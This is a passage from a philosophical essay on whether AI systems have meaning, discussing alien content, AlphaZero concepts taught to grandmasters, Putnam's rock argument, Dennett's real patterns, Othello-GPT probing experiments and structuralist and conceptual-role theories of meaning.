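SmartCredit's label had familiar content, and the only question was how the label got it. A system could also have *alien content*, which people don't or can't express. Cappelen and Dever imagine a town where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies one crucial factor. It lists several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

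A non-human system could express content alien to humans in familiar words. *Neologism learning* adds a new word to a language model by training only that word's vector until the word reliably produces some behaviour, such as one-sentence answers. Researchers can then ask the model what the word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reports that models sometimes answer with what it calls *machine-only synonyms*, words that look wrong to people but produce the same behaviour. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an example in which a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced short answers. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the answers became much shorter.

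The experiment shows only how the model responds to "lack" in an odd request, which isn't enough to conclude that the word means *brief* to this model. The model may use "lack" in the usual way everywhere else. If Grindrod is right that a model's words get their content from the people who use those words, "lack" has its English meaning even here, and the model responds to it strangely. The example still shows that we can't always predict a model's response to a word from what the word means to us.

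Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with content that we can't translate. One is *bridging*, in which we find a content of our own that corresponds well enough to the alien one. For example, a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Similarly, "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. The two don't say the same thing, but someone who treated every "ouch" as a report would manage quite well.

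In *integration*, we learn the alien content ourselves. Suppose a machine's red light flashes whenever it detects a certain feature, and we want a word, "gloobish", to stand for the feature itself, as the machine's signal does. Defining "gloobish" as "has whatever feature makes the red light flash" is too easy. Someone who knows no Greek can similarly define "iliadic" as "whatever the first words of the *Iliad* mean" and be no closer to reading Homer. People often manage something like integration by deferring to experts, as when a patient picks up the name of a disease from a doctor. It is less clear that we can defer to a machine that may know nothing.

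Eklund points out that some cases called "alien" differ from human language much more deeply than others. The factor in the town could resemble "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. "Grue" is a peculiar predicate, but it works like any other. A language whose sentences contain no names or predicates, only expressions of some unfamiliar type, would differ more deeply. A language that describes the world without sentences that can be true or false would differ more deeply still.

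We can't identify such languages by how odd they look. Someone might write "Socrates Plato" under a convention that this means Socrates is Plato. The sentence looks alien, but its content is ordinary. Eklund also considers the reverse possibility, that if language models process sentences very differently from people, their English might look familiar but have an alien underlying structure. Eklund calls this speculation and thinks it faces many problems, including that a general learning mechanism could learn English's actual structure.

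Eklund believes that deeply alien languages are possible, mainly because the arguments against them fail. Davidson said that we can't understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, and David Lewis said that semantics must deal with truth conditions, but both were generalising from languages like ours. This is a fair criticism, and a good reason not to make truth conditions part of the definition of meaning. It gives us no reason to think that any existing machine has such a language, and if we give up truth conditions, we also lose the simplest reply to Alex.

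### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be identified in its network's activity. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) warns that what researchers find may be a machine concept that only overlaps with ours. It recommends giving machine concepts new names, so that we don't assume we already know what they are.

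In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Each layer of the network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector *v* of the same length. Multiplying each entry of *v* by the matching number for the position and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

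To find such vectors, the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which examines many possible continuations before each move and selects one. They compared the selected continuation with weaker ones and looked for a vector whose score was higher at every step of the selected one, or lower for plans that work by avoiding something. Of the vectors that met these conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple.

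This produced far too many candidates, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

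The check for novelty is indirect. It shows that a pattern is less prominent in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster could know the idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first worked through four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

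| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51, or from a quarter to nearly half. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small, because the variation between concepts implies at least 0.3. Chance would still not easily produce a gain this large, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

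In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the black king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop (nine points for six by the usual count) and still stand better. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from zero out of four to two out of four, and the grandmaster described one of AlphaZero's ideas as "not natural".

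The grandmasters may have learned something more general than these concepts, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this worry, though they think such experienced players already do this. The test on the weaker network gives the worry some support, because training on examples of one concept also improved the network's play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. Teaching grandmasters one concept and testing them on another would help check this.

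The old difficulty with pointing also applies here, because a handful of positions exemplifies many ideas. A grandmaster could have learned one that agrees with AlphaZero's on these puzzles but differs from it elsewhere. The researchers can't check this by asking for a definition, because they have none to compare it with. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the position of one's own pieces, but they admit that this description may not capture it.

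A further question is whether the vectors were AlphaZero's own contents before anyone learned them. The researchers found them by comparing its activity on good and bad lines of play, which doesn't by itself show that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves. They could test this by altering the activity along one of these vectors and checking whether the program's plans change as expected from the concept.

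Still, the grandmasters' improvement is decent evidence that people can begin to learn a machine's idea from examples, without a word or definition for it. If these ideas are alien, they are alien only in the mildest of Eklund's senses. AlphaZero and the grandmasters play the same game with the same aim of winning, so both can use a new idea for the same purpose, and the researchers can tell whether a grandmaster is improving. The investigators in the town with the falling lifespans would have a much harder time, because they have only some patients, a flock of birds and a spell of high pressure, and nobody could set them a puzzle with a known solution.

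## Whether organising values into interpretive patterns is enough

According to the pattern criterion, a system has meaning if it organises values into interpretive patterns, whether or not it resembles human understanding. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were learning from patterns of numbers inside a machine, and such patterns may be all a system needs to have meaning.

The word "if" makes organising values into interpretive patterns a sufficient condition for meaning. Something could have meaning in another way, but a single system that met the condition and had no meaning would refute the criterion. The criterion is most plausible as a claim about content, not about understanding or significance.

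### A theory of meaning for people and machines

The criterion is a general form of a theory by Pock and colleagues, who want one account of meaning for people, animals and machines. It goes roughly like this:

1. An experience has no content at first. Someone who has never seen a table notices only that something is there.
2. One experience comes to pick out another. For an animal, a loud noise signifies danger, and for a listener, a name signifies a person. The noise and the name are *signs*, and what they pick out are their *objects*.
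3. Something outside the individual, the *context*, determines which signs go with which objects. For the animal this is its evolutionary biology, and for the listener it is the conventions of a language.
4. An individual who has absorbed part of the context has a *concept*. A child's concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies for the child and everything that signifies fairness.
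5. The child talks and acts, which changes the context from which other people learn.

For a language model, the sign is the text so far and the object is the next token. Training gives the model concepts as clusters of internal features. When the model writes, it adds to the text that people and later models learn from.

None of this requires intentions, but it is doubtful that predicting a word is a way of being about something. A model may predict "mat" after "the cat sat on the", but that phrase isn't about mats. Pock and colleagues could answer that content comes from all such connections together, not from any single one.

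The word "experience" is more problematic. It could mean conscious experience, which nobody has established that language models have. It could also mean any state that an input produces, in which case language models have many experiences, but so does a thermostat. Pock and colleagues seem to need this second sense because they treat tokens as the things a model encounters.

They also consider the objection that any meaning we find in a model is only what we ascribe to it. They reply that the same is true of other people, and nobody should conclude that other people mean nothing. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks ascribing meaning to a thing shows it has none of its own. But we can also ascribe meaning to clouds, so we need a way to tell good ascriptions from bad ones.

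### Delphi and the fake news

Delphi was a research system that judged short descriptions of actions as right or wrong. Its developers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Many people found its answers to moral dilemmas intuitive. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) mentions critics who thought morality was too complex and open-ended for a machine to learn.

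Pock and colleagues imagine a model like Delphi that rates "helping a friend spread fake news" as acceptable. They suggest that this verdict, which most developers would correct as an error, might reveal a system of moral meaning that exists in society. In their view, values such as fairness have long and conflicting histories, which a model absorbs from human writing. Developers who train the model to give approved answers may replace this variety with their own values.

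Some odd verdicts could well reveal such a system. Many people put loyalty to friends above honesty in small matters. But the model might also be reacting to the words "helping a friend", which usually occur in descriptions of good deeds. Researchers could check by asking it about helping a friend poison a well. If the model approved of that too, it would be hard to argue that it had learned anyone's morality.

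Pock and colleagues say that a model grasps morality only if it represents society faithfully, and that it may miss, for example, cultures with mainly oral traditions. On their view, a verdict can be wrong about what people value, which would be impossible if we took every verdict as evidence of some moral system. But the standard for judging a verdict wrong lies outside the model's own patterns.

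### Four senses of "value"

The pattern criterion is hard to assess until we know what "value" means in it. The word has at least four relevant senses:

- *The state of a variable.* A cell in a spreadsheet may have the value 7, and a switch may be on or off.
- *A position in a system of differences.* The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure used "value" for what a word owes to its contrasts with other words.
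- *A moral value or judgement*, such as fairness, or the opinion that lying is wrong.
- *What is good or bad for a system*, as sugar is good for a bacterium.

Pock and colleagues write about moral values. These are easy to confuse with the values of variables inside Delphi, because those variables encode judgements about moral values. Encoding such judgements doesn't make anything good or bad for Delphi.

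If the criterion required moral values, vervets would presumably fail it. If it required things that are good or bad for the system, it would be a claim about significance, and a language model would probably fail. Only the first sense of "values" can apply to every kind of system, so it best suits a criterion meant to cover them all. It also makes the criterion very easy to meet, unless "organises" and "interpretive" are defined strictly.

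A system *organises* values if they depend on one another in a regular way. A list of random numbers contains values but doesn't organise them.

A pattern is "interpretive" in a weak sense if somebody could read it as being about something, and in a strong sense only if the system itself treats one state as standing for something else. Nunes and Antunes favour an even stronger requirement. They draw on Charles Peirce, who held that a sign needs an *interpretant*, roughly the idea that connects it with its object, and they define meaning as a learned connection that matters for some goal. This may be a better account of meaning, but it makes organising values into patterns insufficient, because meaning then also requires learning and a goal.

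### A thermostat, a spreadsheet and a language model

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The curve of the strip and the position of the switch are values, and the thermostat organises them, because one determines the other. Somebody could interpret a bent strip as meaning that the room is cold. The thermostat also responds to the bent strip by turning on the boiler, which is the right response to a cold room, so it satisfies the strong reading too.

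Many people find this result uncomfortable, but the pattern criterion requires only that the thermostat's bent strip has content. That is a smaller claim than the one the AI pioneer John McCarthy made when he wrote that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle emphasised how odd McCarthy's claim sounds.

A household budget spreadsheet has many more values, and its formulas organise them. But if someone changes a column's label from "rent" to "rainfall", the spreadsheet does the same sums. It is about rent only because its owner reads it that way. So it passes on the weak reading but, at least as far as rent is concerned, not on the strong one.

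A language model satisfies the weak reading as easily as the spreadsheet does. Whether it satisfies the strong reading depends on what happens inside it, and we can't learn that from readers' ability to make sense of its text.

### A rock that runs a traffic light

The weak reading is open to the triviality objection. Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that theory implies that the rock has a mind.

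An automaton with three states can control a simple traffic light. Red leads to green, green to amber, and amber back to red. Between 12:00 and 12:06, a rock never repeats its exact physical state, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it slightly. We can therefore give its condition in each minute a different name.

| Minute starting at | Condition of the rock | State of the automaton |
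|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s1* | red |
| 12:01 | *s2* | green |
| 12:02 | *s3* | amber |
| 12:03 | *s4* | red |
| 12:04 | *s5* | green |
| 12:05 | *s6* | amber |

Next we define the rock as "red" when it is in *s1* or *s4*, "green" when it is in *s2* or *s5*, and "amber" when it is in *s3* or *s6*. During these six minutes the rock goes from red to green to amber and then repeats the cycle, as the automaton requires. We could do the same for a chess program by listing its states in order and pairing each with a condition of the rock.

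The rock's states follow one another in the right order, and somebody could read the red ones as meaning *stop*, so on the weak reading the rock has meaning. Alex's pet rock needed an eccentric theory about quartz crystals, but Putnam's method works for any content we like.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that an automaton's rule covers what it *would* do, not only what it does on one occasion. The rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have gone from *s1* into a condition that isn't in the table. The automaton might also have a fault state, flashing amber, that always leads to red. The rock never entered a condition paired with that state, so nothing makes it true that it would have gone from there to red. *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*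 similarly objects that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak.

But Chalmers shows how Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose the rock contains a part that reliably goes through a series of states, like a clock, and a part that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's states with red, green, amber and so on. With the dial at 2, we pair them with a series that begins with flashing amber. Whatever state the rock is in, it will move to the right next state. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

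Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they go through a fixed sequence of states. A clock works this way, whereas what the light at a pedestrian crossing does next depends on whether someone presses the button.

Inputs alone don't solve the problem, though. One device might print 0 whatever number we type, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we give the first device a dial and a complete record of its inputs, we can use a version of Putnam's method to show that it implements the second, even though it does no arithmetic.

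Chalmers therefore treats each state of the automaton as a list of values, one for each part. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rule must hold for every combination of values. Someone could still get around these requirements by making every region record the state of every other region, but the records would grow very quickly. With three parts, they would triple in length at each step, making them about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such an object is conceivable, but suggests that a further condition on its causal structure might rule it out.

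A system's meaning now depends on what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. An alarm that would have gone off whether or not there was smoke gives us no information about smoke, even if the house happens to be on fire. This kind of dependence is stranger for consciousness. Chalmers mentions a puzzle by Tim Maudlin about whether disconnecting an idle part of a system would change its experience at that moment.

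So Chalmers has a good reply to Putnam, but he offers it as an account of when an object performs a computation, not of when it means something. By his account, the thermostat and the spreadsheet both perform computations.

### Patterns that save space

Another repair is to require that the pattern be real and not read into the data by us. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains the difference with pictures of 900 black and white dots. He printed rows of ninety dots, each alternating ten black with ten white, to produce a row of black bars. Then he let random noise change some of the dots.

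We can always describe such a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If noise has erased the bars, mentioning them saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

The traffic light in the rock fails this test. To use the table, we have to state the rock's exact condition in every minute and then add a colour, which is more to write down than before. Millhouse (2021) proposes a related test of the interpretation itself, which measures the length of the shortest program that could work out the pattern's state from the system's physical state. The program for the rock has to contain the table, so it gets a line longer with every further minute, while the program for the thermostat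 needs only one line about the curve of the strip, however long the thermostat runs. This difference gives some substance to the complaint that "*s1* or *s4*" is an artificial state, a complaint Chalmers thought hard to make precise.

A short program could still do the computation that we attribute to the system. For example, we could read an ordinary clock as a chess computer by using a program that counts the ticks and plays the chess itself. We would also have to ask how much of the pattern comes from the clock.

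Real patterns are common, and most of them, like the bars in Dennett's pictures, mean nothing. Dennett is mainly interested in the patterns we find when we describe something as having beliefs and aims. His example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, it will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can run any program, including one that plays chess.

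We could predict what such an arrangement will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could ask what a good chess player would do and usually get the answer in a moment. Describing it in terms of chess saves a great deal of work, while saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm saves almost none, because the explanation in terms of the strip and the switch is just as short. This is a reason to take content much more seriously in the chess player than in the thermostat, without drawing a sharp line between them.

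If content is a real pattern in behaviour, as Dennett holds, two different accounts of what a system means could be equally good. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both get rich, so on Dennett's view both patterns are real, and there may be no fact about which is *the* pattern.

Compression by itself also doesn't show that a system uses its own patterns. Someone who reads English can guess many of the missing letters on a torn page, so the page contains a real pattern. Describing what the text says helps to capture that pattern, but the page does nothing with it.

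### Changing the board in a machine's head

The remaining fix is to require that the system use the pattern. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that an inner state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing.

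The classic experiment used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary token for each square and no description of the board. After training, its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

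Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board by using a *probe*, a small, separate program that learns to infer a fact from a network's internal activity. Here, the fact was whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained network got about a quarter wrong. Simpler *linear* probes, which only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the activity, did poorly.

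Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. Researchers had probed for black and white discs, and this natural human way of describing the board hid a simple pattern. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. When Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine" and "yours", a linear probe classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

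To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, both groups changed its internal activity mid-game so that the probe classified, say, one of the opponent's discs as the player's own. If Othello-GPT used this information, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, its predictions averaged about 2.7 errors when the activity was left unchanged and 0.1 when Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to it. Li and colleagues' method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

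This is strong evidence that the system uses the state. It is also a simple case of misrepresentation, because the altered state stands for a disc that isn't there and leads to moves that would be illegal on the real board.

Othello-GPT's internal board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. It may have shortcuts for nearly full boards, though changing the board representation still affects its moves then.

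### What researchers have found since

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that a good probe result can give a false impression of how sound a network's internal model of the game is. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when they replaced even a few of its moves with other legal ones.

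Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games also represents the rules. They could tell from its internal activity whether a move was legal, and which rule an illegal move had broken. They also measured how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. A score based on these shifts would pick out the illegal move from a random pair of one legal and one illegal move about 68% of the time, and about 75% after they re-described the activity in terms of a few features at a time. They left open for future work whether changing the activity would make the network break a particular rule. There is evidence that Othello-GPT uses its information about the board, but so far these results show only that it carries information about which moves break the rules.

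Putnam's rock argument has a modern version. Researchers often try to show that a network implements a certain algorithm by matching the network's states with the algorithm's and checking that changes to one have the same effect as changes to the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as we like. They also took language models with random weights and matched them perfectly with an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, even though the models couldn't do that task.

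The random models are a more worrying case than the original rock because they meet Chalmers's demand about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Under the right description, they respond to changes just as the algorithm requires.

The proof doesn't work if the matching has to be linear. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's representation of the board with simple linear steps, and their kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so their result isn't an example of the trick. But networks don't always store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the matching could be, which suggests that simplicity reflects something real.

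Geiger and colleagues accept that even a very complicated matching shows, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, but they deny that it always explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with cases nobody has tried. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes match each other if and only if the faces do. If we think the child checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results, we should expect the child to manage with arrows in place of faces too. If the child fails, the inner state we took to stand for sameness stood at best for sameness among a few kinds of things.

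This demand also deals with the rock, since a table of six minutes tells us nothing about the seventh.

### The version that survives

The pattern criterion fails if "interpretive" means only that somebody could interpret the pattern. On a stronger and much more plausible version, a system's states have content if a fairly simple mapping connects them with what they are about, the mapping still holds in new cases, and the system uses those states, so that changing one makes it behave as if the world were different. None of these conditions requires a resemblance to human understanding, and cases can be borderline because simplicity is a matter of degree.

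The thermostat still passes, because if someone bends the strip in a warm room, the boiler comes on as if the room were cold. It seems better to accept that the strip has a very small amount of content than to add a condition that excludes the thermostat. This doesn't commit us to saying that the thermostat understands anything, and the content explains hardly anything that the strip's bending doesn't.

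Othello-GPT raises a harder question about *which* content a state has. It received only lists of tokens, and nothing connected them with discs on a physical board. The same lists could have come from a quite different process, much like the English-looking text of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imagined community. The state we describe as "my disc on this square" may be about only a position in an abstract structure. Whether it could be about more than that depends partly on how much content the relations among signs can supply.

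Using a representation is also different from understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build models of the world, and connected this with a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) agrees that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But the experiments don't show that the trained network could discover new rules, as someone who understood the game might.

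The surviving version also explains little about mistakes that nobody engineered. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, which it gets wrong. We could equally say it follows a slightly odder algorithm perfectly. They think the simple description may be more useful, or that the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it, but a pattern alone doesn't settle which algorithm the network ought to follow.

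The same problem arises for the model that approves of helping a friend spread fake news. Researchers could look for an inner state that tracks loyalty, change it, and see whether the model's verdicts on other dilemmas about friends also change. If they did, the verdict on fake news would probably belong to a pattern that the model uses, and Pock and colleagues would have better evidence for their reading. But the model might still have either a morality that ranks loyalty above truth or a more ordinary one that it applied badly.

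## Meaning from relations among signs alone

Othello-GPT learned the layout of an Othello board from lists of tokens alone. Some theorists think every sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs, and such lists contain many of these relations. The idea goes back to Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which two colleagues compiled after his death, partly from his students' lecture notes.

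### Sheep, mutton and the five-franc piece

French speakers use "mouton" for both a sheep and its meat, while English speakers call the meat "mutton". According to Saussure, "mouton" and "sheep" can have the same *signification*, because both can stand for the idea of the animal. But they differ in *value*, which is a word's place among the other words of its language. "Sheep" applies to fewer things than "mouton" because English also has "mutton".

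Languages also divide up renting differently. French uses "louer" for what both the tenant and the landlord do, while German has "mieten" for the tenant and "vermieten" for the landlord. Saussure argues that if words merely labelled ideas that existed before language, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language. This goes too far, because people can distinguish two ideas without having a separate word for each, as French speakers do with paying rent and collecting it. But the examples do show that pointing to what a word stands for doesn't fully explain how people use it.

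Saussure compares words with coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, we have to know what it buys, such as a certain amount of bread, and how it compares with other coins. The silver in it doesn't determine its worth. Similarly, chess players who lose a knight can replace it with any other object, provided they treat it as a knight. Saussure concludes that "in language there are only differences", but adds that this is true only of sounds and ideas considered separately. He considers the pairing of a sound with an idea to be something positive.

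A knight in chess has the same value whether a person or a computer plays it, because its value depends on the rules of the game and not on what goes on in the player's head. If meaning is value, a machine's signs could have meaning without anything like a human mind behind them. Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, applies this to Word2Vec by treating the written word as Saussure's sound and its vector as his idea, which gives a theory of meaning that refers to neither minds nor things in the world.

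Saussure refers to minds throughout his theory. He describes both halves of a sign as psychological and says that only a community can fix a sign's value. Anyone who removes minds from his account has to explain why relations among signs still amount to meaning.

### Language apart from thought

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, takes up this task in *Language Machines* (2025). In an interview with Robin Manley, he explains that structuralists, who developed Saussure's ideas, put the whole system of signs first. Reference to particular things, such as a rock or someone's mother, is only one function the system makes possible. A language model seems to fit this account, since training compresses a vast amount of text into a single mathematical object and a user's question draws a sample from it. The object contains relations among signs and, in Weatherby's view, no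 psychology.

Readers can't reliably tell machine text from human writing. Weatherby takes this as evidence that engineers "have basically captured language along its most essential axis", although he denies that they have captured intelligence. This is a good argument against people who say that machine text isn't really language, but it is weaker against someone who asks what the text is about, because defenders of the Chinese Room already grant that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

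Weatherby uses the term *remainder humanism* for the habit of defining human beings by whatever machines can't yet do. When a machine learns to do something, the remainder humanist replies that people do it better or more truly. Weatherby thinks Emily Bender does this by making the speaker's intent the essence of language, and the linguist Noam Chomsky does it by identifying language with cognition. He also applies the term to people who expect machines to surpass us at everything, because they too ask what will be left for human beings.

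It is fair to criticize people who choose a new standard only after machines have passed the previous one, but Grice did not do this. He tied meaning to intentions in 1957, when no machine could hold a conversation, to explain cases such as bus bells and planted handkerchiefs. His condition may still be too demanding.

*Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Weatherby's book, welcomes the return to Saussure but objects that Weatherby neglects inference. According to the reviewer, a parrot that has learned to say "That's red!" whenever it sees something red doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured and aren't green. This view, called *inferentialism*, also explains meaning by relations, but between sentences that people give as reasons for one another. If that is correct, Weatherby can't separate language from cognition as cleanly as he wants.

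As a compromise, the reviewer suggests that Weatherby has described a layer of meaning that is real but comes before thought. "That's strange" and "that's queer" can support much the same conclusions, but the second has associations that the first lacks. Language models learn such associations together with the logical connections, and nothing in the text labels which is which. The reviewer thinks this may explain why models have generally been better at style than at consistency, and suggests that training them to reason step by step helps separate the logical connections from the associations.

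*Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025) finds two other gaps in the book. It seems to treat Indo-European languages as representative of all language, and it ignores aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The second omission is a pity because people with aphasia could provide evidence about how separable language and thought are.

### Stamps made of glass

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) also explain meaning by relations, but by relations inside the thinker. They defend *conceptual-role theory*, which holds that a concept's meaning comes from the part it plays in a system's thinking.

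A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill argue that no one could have considered all these possible stamps in advance, so the things the word refers to can't determine the concept. In each example, roughly, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Having the concept means connecting it in the right way with payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, the physics equation *F* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them.

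On this theory, what a language model means depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so we can't tell what it means from its design or from the fact that it learned to predict words. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model these relations because human concepts shaped the text, much as we can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon. The theory doesn't require the relations to match ours, so a system with very different relations could have alien content.

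The theory makes it hard to say when two people mean the same thing. When shops began to accept credit cards, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps, and Piantadosi and Hill count it as a strength that the concept of a stamp changes along with the concept of payment. But on this theory, someone who thinks stamps are free has a different concept of a stamp from someone who knows they cost money. Yet the two seem to disagree about the same things, and the simplest explanation is that both are referring to stamps. Piantadosi and Hill allow for reference, but only as one optional part of a concept's role.

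### Three words and a quarter turn

A small example shows what relations provide and what they leave out. Suppose a toy model represents each word by two numbers, (*x*, *y*), which we can draw as an arrow from the centre of a page. We rotate the page a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*).

| Word | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| sheep | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
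| goat | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| coin | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) |

The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. Every arrow here has length 5, so we divide by 25:

- sheep and goat: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96
- goat and coin: (3 × −3 + 4 × 4) / 25 = 0.28
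- sheep and coin: (4 × −3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0

After the turn, every number in the table is different, but the similarities are the same. The similarity between sheep and goat, for instance, is (−3 × −4 + 4 × 3) / 25, which is again 0.96. The pair (−3, 4) used to represent "coin" and now represents "sheep". A model that relied only on the similarities would behave exactly as before.

According to *Computation and its Connotations*, two Word2Vec networks that start from different random numbers and learn from the same text tend to arrive at the same relative values. Like the replacement knight, each learned number matters only through its relations to the others.

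### Newman's objection

Suppose we see only the three similarities and not the words. We could pair the first sign with a teapot, the second with the Moon and the third with last Tuesday. We could then invent a relation, "glim", that holds to degree 0.96 between the teapot and the Moon, 0.28 between the Moon and Tuesday, and 0 between the teapot and Tuesday. The three things now match the three signs exactly, and we could do the same with any other three things.

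The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) recounts Newman's reply that Russell could then say only that *some* relation gives the world that structure. Such a relation always exists if there are enough objects, so we would have learned only how many objects there are. Putnam's argument about the rock works in a similar way.

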